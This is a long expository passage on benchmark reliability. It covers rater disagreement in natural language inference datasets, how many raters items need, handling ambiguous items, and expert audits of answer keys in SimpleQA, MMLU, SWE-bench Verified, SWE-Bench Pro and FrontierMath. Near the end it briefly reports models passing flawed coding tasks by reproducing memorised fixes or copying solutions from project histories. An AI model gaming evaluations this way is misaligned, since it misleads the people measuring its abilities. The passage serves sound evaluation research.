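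High human agreement can also show that the problem is the model rather than a vague task. In *EUDAIMONIA*, people agreed 95 percent of the time on whether a reply used tricks to prolong the conversation, but GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, agreed with them only 57.5 percent of the time. People could apply the rule consistently, so the builders had good reason to examine how GPT-5.4 interpreted it. If people had also agreed only 60 percent of the time, the builders would have had reason to check the rule's wording first.

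When a model scores far below human agreement, the gap is good evidence that the model can improve, since people are finding something in the items that it misses. The evidence weakens as the model approaches the human rate. A model that scores 93 percent where people agree on 94 percent of items may have almost no real errors left, or it may share the raters' mistakes and still miss many items. A third person's answers won't show which is true if that person is likely to make the same mistakes. The benchmark's builder then has to examine the items where the model and the key differ, along with a sample of those where they match.

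## Questions on which many raters still disagree

If raters disagreed only out of carelessness, adding more raters would resolve the disagreement, because their mistakes would scatter and one answer would clearly get the most votes. Two studies tested this by asking dozens of people the same questions. Both used *natural language inference*, in which the reader takes one sentence as true and decides whether a second sentence follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). SNLI and MNLI, two widely used datasets for this task, use the majority label of five raters as the answer key.

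### Fifty answers, then a hundred

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five published datasets and showed every pair to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers rated each pair on a slider from −50 (the second sentence was definitely false) to 50 (it was definitely true). The researchers dropped 14 workers whose answers differed greatly from everyone else's and 37 who gave too few usable answers. After a few further exclusions, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 answers each.

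The researchers tested whether the answers to each pair gathered around one point on the scale or several. For each pair, they set aside ten answers and fitted two curves to the rest: a single bell curve, which is what one true answer plus random noise would produce, and a mixture that could have several peaks. Where the two curves differed, the mixture usually predicted the ten answers better, which would not happen if the extra peaks came only from the chance selection of workers. On 20 percent of the pairs, a second peak carried more than a fifth of the weight, and there was rarely a third. Most pairs had a single peak, so one label summarizes them fairly.

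*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) doubled the number of raters. Its dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. For the items from SNLI and MNLI, only three of the five original raters had agreed. The other items are the full development set of αNLI, where raters choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

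The researchers used five easy questions to screen out careless workers, and about 40 percent of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI items failed. Those who passed were trained and then given hidden test questions as they worked. Even so, their accuracy levelled off at about 92 percent on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. Up to eight or so of the 100 labels on an item may therefore be mistakes, so a split of 93 to 7 is not evidence of real disagreement.

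Workers split 50 to 50 on whether a description of a person "gliding with a huge parachute" at sunrise implies that the person is "falling to safety". Careless mistakes can't explain such an even split.

| Items | Number | New majority differs from the old key | Second crowd of 100 chose the same majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original vote 3 to 2 | 1,514 | 25.0% | 94% |
| MNLI, original vote 3 to 2 | 1,599 | 31.8% | 86% |
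| αNLI, full development set | 1,532 | 10.6% | 97% |

The changed majorities are less alarming than they look, because the relabelled SNLI and MNLI items were doubtful to begin with. They make up 3.8 and 5.1 percent of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 items each. These are lower bounds, since nobody relabelled the other items on this scale. Some of the old majorities probably arose by chance. Three of the original five raters thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, while 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neutral". Five people drawn from that larger group would produce such a majority about 0.3 percent of the time, which could still happen up to 30 times in a set of 10,000.

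The last column of the table comes from samples of 200 items that Nie and colleagues gave to a separate crowd. On the MNLI items, two crowds of 100 people disagreed about the majority label 14 percent of the time. The proportions choosing each label were much more consistent between crowds, so they describe a contested item more reliably than the majority label does. On a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no overlap), the two crowds were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart.

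A unanimous vote among five raters was a much better sign that other raters would agree. In a pilot, 100 SNLI items with unanimous votes each received 50 new labels. The new labels for each item varied about as much as they would if the only cause were raters making careless mistakes 8 percent of the time.

Neither study shows how much disagreement would survive careful thought. The median worker on ChaosNLI spent 10 to 13 seconds on an item.

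### Why raters disagree

Jiang and de Marneffe, in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), sort the causes into ten categories under three headings: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the instructions, and the behaviour of the raters. For someone who has to repair an answer key, a division by possible remedy is more useful:

- Unclear wording. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. Rewording fixes this.
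- Missing context. The best reply to "How are babies made?" depends on whether a child is asking. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) use this example in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, which tests how models answer children aged 7 to 11.
- Several correct answers. In one αNLI item, Uncle Jock is rich for a year and then poor again. Asked whether he had spent extravagantly or managed his money badly, 48 people chose the first explanation and 52 the second. Both are good explanations, and they may describe the same events.
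- Vague category borders. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters split over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. The word has no exact threshold, so a builder would have to invent one.
- Differences of value or culture. One person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another doesn't, and both would say the same next week. Arif and colleagues judge advice to children under separate rules for China, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, because expectations about family roles and privacy differ.
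- Plain mistakes. One rater decided that the Jesuits had helped to convert people in Asia, although the text said that little effort had been made to convert anyone. The rater's written reason had nothing to do with either sentence.

These causes overlap, and some disagreements are hard to assign to just one. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes raters who disagreed because some had not thought of a scenario that others had, and suggests that they would have agreed on a label if they had talked. A rater who misses a scenario has made a kind of mistake, but might not notice it by rereading the sentence.

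Adding context also doesn't reliably reduce disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski swapped one word in sentences from Wikipedia and showed raters the two words alone, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by the changed sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with each step, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, raters agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but when the text described boating on a particular canal, most ruled picnicking out and a smaller group stayed neutral. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the extra variance. The evidence that raters split into separate groups grew between words and sentences but hardly at all between sentences and paragraphs.

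### Telling mistakes from defensible differences

A split vote doesn't show who, if anyone, was wrong. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to find out. Four raters, the first author and master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four saw all 1,933 pairs of label and reason with the names removed, and judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label.

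The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who gave it stood by their own reason the second time. By that rule, 129 of the 878 different labels on the 500 items, or about 15 percent, were errors. The other 749 labels average 1.5 per item, so at least a quarter of the items kept two or more labels that someone still defended. Errors and defensible differences were both common, at least among these contested items.

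Whether a label counts as an error can depend on who judges the reason given for it, as an item about newspaper inserts shows. The text says that a price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and raters had to judge whether inserts can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neutral" because the text gives only a lower limit, and everyone accepted their reasons. One chose "contradiction" because 5 cents is not $5, but later rejected that reason. Two of the other three raters still found it convincing, so the label is valid if those three vote on it but an error if the rater who chose it decides. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues let the other three raters decide on every label, only 642 labels remained valid, or 1.3 per item.

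To test whether unpopular labels tend to be wrong, they also ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them. Of the 100 least-chosen labels, 35 were errors, more than twice the base rate, but someone still defended the other 65. A builder who discarded these 100 labels as noise would have lost nearly two defensible labels for each error removed. Ranking labels by how rarely the other three raters approved of the reasons for them put 47 errors in the top 100. GPT-4, which also saw the reasons, found 46.

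The method is weak because it depends on people recognising their own mistakes. A rater with a firm misconception will approve the same wrong label twice, and a rater who has just read three colleagues' reasons may give up a good answer. Agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after raters checked their own labels, and to 0.69 after their colleagues checked them. Some of the last increase is automatic, because removing the labels that colleagues reject leaves the ones they accept.

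Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data with a model that separates the difficulty of an item, a rater's lasting habits and momentary slips. When they counted every label that differed from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. For a typical rater, their estimates imply that the error rate rises from about 6 to 35 percent. This result is partly circular, since they used the same raters' labels to identify the ambiguous items. But when they counted a label as an error only if the rater later rejected it, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items.

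The raters who disagreed with the consensus mostly stood by their answers. Anyone who measures mistakes by distance from the majority will count far too many on ambiguous items.

Raters who choose the same label can also interpret an item differently. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected 1,415 explanations for 122 items and found that people sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, add that two explanations are more likely to mean the same thing when they use the same type of reasoning than when they merely support the same label. A percentage of matching answers omits these differences, but raters could record them with little effort by giving a one-sentence reason for each label.

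### Whether disagreement is information

Chew and colleagues credit Aroyo and Welty (2015) and Plank (2022) with the view that disagreement often reflects a real plurality of meanings. Plank calls such disagreement *human label variation*. The best evidence for this view is that new groups of raters split in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions show how people read the item, and a majority label discards them. For example, a comment that 51 percent of people find toxic gets the same label in the answer key as one that 99 percent find toxic. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to convey this uncertainty so that whoever uses a model's output can decide what to do where people would disagree.

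There are also practical objections. Many benchmarks exist to rank models, which requires a rule for deciding whether an answer counts. Collecting 100 labels per item is expensive, and for a question about a date, the labels would mostly show how many people know the date. Careless labels are also common, as the failure rate on ChaosNLI's entry test shows. Even the linguistics students in *VariErr NLI* withdrew 11 percent of what they had written.

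These positions are closer than they sound. Plank, who co-wrote *VariErr NLI*, noted in slides for the NLPerspectives workshop (2024) that existing datasets contain both annotation errors and legitimate variation. The remaining dispute is mostly about what a task should measure. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount that when researchers first defined natural language inference, Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise rules about which inferences count, while Manning wanted a task that came naturally to untrained people. A rater who infers too much has made an error under precise rules, but is part of the right answer if the task is to predict what people infer. Benchmark builders can't interpret a split vote until they choose between these goals.

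Reasonable people differ about child safety, but a benchmark on it still has to give verdicts. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to early signs of risk, such as a request for help in impersonating an adult whom a child trusts. Parents judged whether replies were acceptable, at first without formal criteria because the researchers wanted ordinary parental judgement. A second parent independently judged the replies to 30 of the prompts, and the two parents agreed on 78.0 percent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.525.

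Those two figures imply that chance agreement was about 54 percent, so the parents used both labels often. Unlike the low kappa in the Korean audit, this one doesn't result from lopsided data. Parents also compared pairs of replies to the same prompt. They disagreed on 29.2 percent of 120 comparisons, and chose opposite winners in 17.5 percent of all comparisons.

*CAREBench* turns such judgements into verdicts with a panel of three AI judges. The panel rates each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 and fails it at a weighted average of 1.7 or more. Its kappa with the parents was 0.55, so it agrees with a parent about as well as another parent does. The models' failure rates ran from 2.3 to 58.0 percent, a gap that would remain under a stricter or more lenient parent's standard. But the order of three models with similar rates above 30 percent could depend on whose standard the cut-off reflects. A single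 psychologist labelled three clinical categories. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure for these, and we don't know whether a second clinician would have chosen the same labels.

### How many raters an item needs

For a two-option item, the number of raters a builder needs depends on how evenly people are divided. The table shows roughly how many are needed for a 95 percent chance that their majority matches the majority of the whole population.

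| Division in the population | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 3 |
| 80 to 20 | 7 |
| 70 to 30 | 15 |
| 60 to 40 | 65 |
| 55 to 45 | 270 |
| 50 to 50 | no number is enough |

Three raters are more than enough for clear items but nearly useless for close ones, and a benchmark builder doesn't know in advance which items are close. Estimating what share of people would give each answer takes more raters. If 70 percent of people would give a particular answer, an estimate from ten raters has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 raters has a margin of about 9.

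*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examines the same problem for whole benchmarks. It compares two ways to divide a fixed number of human answers, either across many items with few raters each or across fewer items with many raters each.

The researchers simulated the choice. For each item, the simulation first draws a division of opinion, following patterns fitted to five real datasets about toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations, offensive language and tweets about jobs. It then draws answers for the human raters and for two models. Model A is designed to be better: it answers in exactly the same proportions as people, while Model B's proportions are mixed with random noise. After 1,000 repetitions, the researchers check whether a significance test detects the difference between A and B.

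For every dataset, at least one way of scoring could account for disagreement among raters with 1,000 human answers or fewer in total, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual 1, 3 or 5 raters are often too few and that the right number depends on the score. If a benchmark only checks whether a model matches the majority label, adding items generally helps more than adding raters. If it compares the full range of opinion, it needs more raters.

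*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that these budgets were too low. People who rate many items bring the same habits to each one, so 20 labels from one strict rater contain less information than 20 labels from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues resampled real raters instead of simulating them, and tracked who had rated what where the data allowed. The table gives the smallest budget that separated the two models when 30 percent of model B's answers were noise, and the best number of raters at that budget.

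| Dataset | Budget for matching the majority label | Raters per item | Budget for matching the spread | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, raters tracked | 5,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Offensive language, not tracked | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments, not tracked | 500 | 1 | 500 | 9 |
| Toxic comments, tracked | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 |

Tracking the raters raised the budget for majority labels on toxic comments fivefold. The table also shows that the advice to prefer more items over more raters per item holds for toxic comments, where one rater per item was best, but not for the other two datasets, where 40 and 100 raters per item were best.

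The percentage of agreement can hide differences in how much one rater's answer reveals about an item. According to the patterns fitted in *Forest vs Tree*, two raters would agree on about 64 percent of the toxic comments and 61 percent of the offensive-language items. Opinion on the comments ranges from nearly everyone saying yes to nearly everyone saying no, so a single answer reveals a good deal about an item. On most of the offensive-language items, opinion divides roughly two to one in the same direction, so a single answer reveals very little. Chance-corrected agreement shows the difference, at about 0.27 for the comments and 0.10 for the offensive-language items.

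These results don't show that factual questions, such as naming capital cities, need 40 raters, because all the datasets concern judgements on which people differ. The simulated "better" model imitates a crowd perfectly, so on an item that divides people 70 to 30, it gives the minority answer 30 percent of the time. Each model also gives as many answers per item as there are raters, whereas most benchmarks score one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) makes the opposite recommendation for a different purpose. It found that, with a fixed budget, rating a full set of documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice each. The study compared only one rating with two, so it doesn't show whether ten would have been better.

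A small pilot would be more useful to most builders than any standard number of raters. Having 20 raters each answer 50 items requires 1,000 answers and shows whether opinion is lopsided, evenly divided or different from item to item.

### What to do with an ambiguous item

The simplest way to handle a question on which raters disagree is to delete it, as SimpleQA did whenever two trainers gave different answers. The remaining answer keys are easier to defend, and the scores are easier to interpret. But the benchmark then leaves out the hard cases, so it can't show whether a model notices a second reading, asks what the user meant or picks one meaning with false confidence. Deleting these questions will also inflate the models' scores. When Nie and colleagues tested models from 2020, accuracy fell from about 90 percent on the items with the most human agreement to about 50 percent on those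 with the least.

Deleting ambiguous items can change which model scores higher. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are ambiguous. Model X gets 96 percent of the clear items and 50 percent of the ambiguous ones right, while model Y gets 94 and 80 percent. Y leads 92.6 to 91.4 on the full set, but X leads 96 to 94 once the ambiguous items are deleted. Relying on a small panel's votes will also delete the wrong items. A rule that removed every SNLI item with a 3 to 2 vote would have removed the item about the woman with the headphones, on which 93 of 100 people agree.

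A rewritten question covers the same topic but tests a different skill. Once it specifies driving distance, for example, a model no longer has to notice that "distance" was vague. Arif and colleagues measured how large such a change can be. They wrote 500 questions that a child might ask, first with no sign of who was asking, then with hints that it was a child. In a third version, they kept the plain question and told the model the child's age. An AI judge scored the replies of 13 models from 1 to 5. Scores rose by 0.89 points with the hints and by 1.67 points with the age.

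The judge used a rubric for children in all three versions, so a reply written for an adult lost points even when nothing suggested the user was a child. That is defensible as a test of caution, because real children often don't mention their age. Stating the age tests whether a model can talk to a child it knows about, which is an easier task but also worth testing. If the builder adds anything, new raters should answer the new version, because the paragraph about the canal made people disagree more.

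Accepting several answers suits items like the one about Uncle Jock, where both options are right, because models are no longer penalised for a choice that people also make. But it makes random guessing more successful. With three possible labels and one accepted answer, a random guess is right 33 percent of the time. This would rise to 50 percent if a benchmark accepted every label that survived the raters' own checks in *VariErr NLI*. A model can also get full marks without identifying the second answer, unless the builder requires it to list every valid one.

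Pavlick and Kwiatkowski and Nie and colleagues both recommend scoring models against the spread of human answers. Nie and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p is the human distribution over the labels, q is the model's and m is the average of the two, then

distance = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

where KL(p‖m) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all labels. On the parachute item, a model that gives each of the two popular labels a probability of 50 percent has a distance of 0 from the human answers. A model that is certain of one of them has a distance of 0.56. On the MNLI items, the 2020 models came no closer to the human distribution than a baseline that gave all three labels equal probability, although they predicted the majority label much better than chance.

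This method uses all of the disagreement, but it tests how well a model predicts how raters will answer. If 30 percent of raters share a misconception, a model scores best by assigning it a probability of 30 percent. That is appropriate for a benchmark of public opinion but not for one of medicine. The method also needs enough raters to measure the spread of answers because, as the estimates for emotion labels showed, small panels make people look more unanimous than they are.

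The last option is to keep ambiguous items and report their scores separately. Separate scores, like those *DelegationBench* reports for its unanimous and split scenarios, show whether a model's lead comes from questions with clear answers. The ambiguous items still need their own scoring rule, and there are usually too few of them to measure a score precisely.

For most benchmarks with a single headline score, the best compromise seems to be to keep one answer for each clear item and use the ambiguous items to test something that a single answer key can't measure. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that systems need to capture why interpretations differ, not only predict the spread of human answers. A benchmark could ask a model whether the bird sentence has more than one reading and what the readings are. Raters who disagree about which reading is more natural could still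 agree on the answers to those questions.

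## What experts found when they re-examined published keys

Auditors of a published benchmark can see which items strong models keep failing, an advantage that the people who checked it before release didn't have. Their findings are the most direct test of those earlier checks. Across five well-known benchmarks, the share of checked items in which auditors found faults ranged from about 9 to 87 percent, but they chose those items in very different ways.

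| Benchmark | Items checked | How the auditors chose them | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1,218 of 4,326 | left over after cuts for repetition, balance and other reasons | 145 removed (11.9%) |
| MMLU | 5,700 of 14,042 | 100 at random from each subject | over 9%, or an estimated 6.49% of the full set |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | a strong model often failed them | 82 (59.4%) |
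| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 | a program flagged them as suspicious | 200 according to AI agents, 249 according to engineers |
| FrontierMath | all 350 | no selection | 147 (42%) |

### Why SimpleQA shrank to 1,000 questions

In 2025, a team at Google rebuilt SimpleQA and kept fewer than a quarter of its questions. The counts in *SimpleQA Verified* show that the team dropped most of the other 3,326 for reasons unrelated to the answer key.

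| Reason for dropping a question | Questions |
|---|---|
| It cited the same web page as another question | 1,231 |
| It closely resembled another question | 431 |
| It relied on a website that restricts the use of its content by AI developers | 809 |
| Its topic or type of answer was too common in the set | 637 |
| It was ambiguous, or sources gave conflicting answers | 145 |
| Leading models all answered it correctly | 73 |

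SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Their answer keys may all be right, but a benchmark of general knowledge doesn't need that many questions on such a narrow topic.

Only the 145 ambiguous or conflicting questions bear on the quality of the keys. To find them, the researchers compared the keys of the 1,218 remaining questions with the cited web pages and with answers from models that could search the web. They dropped a question if it was clearly ambiguous or if sources supported different answers. For numbers, they allowed a 5 percent margin.

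The 145 questions are 11.9 percent of those the team examined, about four times the 2.8 percent that SimpleQA's builders found when a third trainer answered 1,000 questions. The rates differ partly because the builders looked for faults only where the third trainer's answer didn't match the key, while the Google team looked for conflicting sources on every question. The team's earlier cuts probably also raised its rate. When choosing between similar questions, it preferred those that three models had all got wrong, which favors questions with bad keys as well as hard ones. The team also corrected some keys without dropping the question and doesn't report how many. The 11.9 percent is therefore a poor estimate for SimpleQA as a whole, but it suggests that the builders' 3 percent was too low.

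Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when the team removed the 145 doubtful questions. Letting the grader accept a range of numbers added another 1.9 points, almost as much as removing the questions had. For instance, the key for the number of UN volunteers in 2019 had been 8,282, and the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The team then dropped the 73 easy questions to keep the benchmark hard, which lowered the score to 55.6. That is only half a point above Gemini's 55.1 on the original set, so comparing only the first and last scores would suggest that the cleaning had no effect.

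The published score differences imply that two pairs among the 13 models changed places, with DeepSeek R1 overtaking Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini overtaking Claude Sonnet 4. These changes may be due to how the questions were chosen rather than to better keys. The team deliberately favoured questions that GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model got wrong, and GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all lost between 3.5 and 4.4 points.

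### MMLU

MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions that students collected from free online sources. It covers 57 subjects, from virology to law. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. Under the protocol, the experts first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the key. Where they could, they also traced the question to its original source.

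Gema and colleagues found faults in more than 9 percent of the sample. Because the sample gives small subjects as much weight as large ones, they separately estimated the rate for the full benchmark at 6.49 percent, or about 900 questions.

These faults include much more than wrong keys. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of 100 questions. About a third of its questions had a wrong key, including one where the keyed answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. In college chemistry, someone had copied questions badly, so that the end of a long question became option A and the real option D was lost. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. The law questions assume American law without saying so, and two American lawyers would probably agree on the keyed answers without noticing the omission.

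The auditors also disagreed with each other, more in some subjects than in others. Kappa for whether a question had any fault was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, where a proof or a calculation can settle the matter, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Suppose that two auditors each flagged 57 of the 100 virology questions. A kappa of 0.67 would then mean that they gave the same verdict on about 84 questions and that both flagged 49. The error rate would be 49 percent if both auditors had to flag a question, and 65 percent if one were enough. Either rate is terrible for a benchmark, but the 57 percent figure is only a rough estimate.

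#### Changes in the ranking

Removing the faulty virology questions raised the scores of ten leading models from 55–60 percent to 86–93 percent.

The reported changes in ranking are much weaker evidence. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first in virology, but the 16th place comes from a longer list of models. Among the same ten models, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 sound questions were left, and the best and worst models were three questions apart, with 40 right answers (93 percent) and 37 (86 percent).

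Another reported change can't be due to the answer keys. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91 percent on all questions to 43 percent on the sound ones. GPT-4 could miss 9 percent of all the questions and 57 percent of the sound ones only if roughly four fifths of the questions were faulty, far more than in virology. The drop more likely came from a difference in how the researchers ran the model or read its answers.

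On professional law and formal logic, models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the questions during training. Memorisation is a plausible explanation when the key is plainly wrong, but unclear questions also count as faulty, and a model can guess the intended answer to an unclear question without having seen it before.

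Gema and colleagues also tested whether models could replace the auditors. Claude 3 Opus, given web passages to consult, caught more than 80 percent of the faulty questions, but it also flagged so many sound ones that the team judged the method inadequate. The December 2026 study covered in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) instead compared newer models' answers with the key.

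### How developers screened SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench offers a harder test of human screening, because professionals screened its tasks under a strict rule and other professionals later checked the result. Its tasks come from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and has to fix the problem. The answer key is a set of automatic tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Some of the tests fail until the problem is fixed, and others check that the fix hasn't damaged anything else. The key can be wrong without containing a false statement, since it may reject a good fix that differs from the developers'.

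OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the problem report was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. If any of them gave a 2 or 3 on either, or reported another serious problem, OpenAI discarded the task.

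This filtering removed 68.3 percent of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained and released them as SWE-bench Verified. It published all the individual ratings with the announcement but did not report a rate of agreement.

A single veto is the strictest rule that a panel of three can apply. WinoGrande required only a majority. Under a single veto, one developer's mistake is enough to discard a sound task. If each developer wrongly rejected 20 percent of the sound tasks, independently of the others, the panel would discard 49 percent of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but accepted this to have more confidence in the remaining tasks.

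GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original benchmark's tasks and, with the best available software around it, 33.2 percent of the new one's. Some of the gain could have come from a larger share of easy tasks, but models also did better on the new benchmark when tasks of similar difficulty were compared, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible ones.

### Why OpenAI abandoned it

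A year and a half later, engineers re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team verified every problem they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent).

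- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. For one of them, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", a name that the problem report never mentions. A solution that does the same job under another name fails at once.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One project had fixed three problems in a single update. The benchmark's description covers one of them, while the tests cover all three.
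- The other seven had various faults.

Three developers had accepted every one of these 82 tasks in 2024. If each developer had independently noticed 80 percent of the faulty tasks, only one faulty task in 125 would have escaped all three, and the finished benchmark would have contained at most about nine. The auditors found 82, so unanimous approval by three trained professionals guaranteed much less than it seemed to. Either each developer noticed far fewer than 80 percent of the faulty tasks, or the three tended to overlook the same ones, or the engineers in 2026 applied a stricter standard. The published figures don't show which of these explanations is right.

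The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, which are more likely than others to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark, and if the auditors' judgements are right, that is a minimum, because they didn't examine the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, cites Epoch's earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks, or 25 to 50, were faulty. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

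If no honest solution could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, so the leading models were already close to that limit.

Some models could solve tasks with overly strict tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning drew on memorized release notes for a parameter that the tests required but the problem report didn't specify. When prompted with a few details, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced original fixes or descriptions word for word. This is *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises scores, whereas overly strict tests lower them. Raters can't detect it by checking a task, however well they agree,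 because it depends on what the model was trained on.

OpenAI gave both problems as reasons to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place.

### Five engineers per task on SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted until July 2026. By then, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI had audited those tasks too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of them are broken.

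A program first examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. After several independent rounds, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark.

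For the other review, OpenAI trained experienced software engineers on the benchmark's purpose, the types of fault and borderline cases. Five engineers examined each task, forming their own judgement from the description, the tests and the original solution before seeing the program's analysis. Each engineer recorded the type of fault and its severity, and OpenAI sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. OpenAI counted 249 tasks, or 34.1 percent, as broken in this review.

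OpenAI doesn't report how often the five engineers agreed with each other. The 74 percent overlap it reports is between the engineers' judgements and the types of fault the agents had identified. Without the individual labels, nobody can tell whether the typical broken task had five votes against it or three.

The totals limit how well the two reviews can have agreed on whether a task was broken. If the tasks the agents judged broken were all among those the engineers judged broken, the reviews agreed on 237 of the 286 tasks, or 83 percent. If the overlap was as small as the totals allow, they agreed on 163, or 57 percent. Kappa would be 0.51 in the first case, which is only moderate agreement, and −0.22 in the second.

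OpenAI's announcement also doesn't explain how the engineers' votes led to a total of 249. "Not broken" wasn't the most common label for any of the 286 tasks, yet OpenAI left 37 of them out of the count. It must have applied a further rule, perhaps a minimum severity.

The engineers saw only tasks that the program had flagged, so they had reason to expect a fault in each. Nobody reviewed the other 445, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks among them. OpenAI could have addressed both problems by mixing in, say, 100 unflagged tasks without telling the engineers which they were. The engineers' verdicts on those tasks would have shown how many faults the program missed, or how readily engineers find fault with any task they are given.

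#### Broken tasks that models pass

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3 percent, which means it passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken.

Some of these tasks have tests that accept an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the most common issue for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, while the agents put it at 4.1 percent. Even if the model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed what the tests required or had help. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

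Removing the broken tasks would therefore raise the scores of models that write correct but unconventional solutions and lower the scores of models that rely on lenient tests or copied fixes.

### Errors that expert mathematicians missed

An early estimate of a benchmark's error rate can be far from a later one, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. Most of the problems would take a specialist hours to solve, and the hardest would take days. When the benchmark appeared, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Other reviewers then rechecked a random selection and found errors in about one problem in 20.

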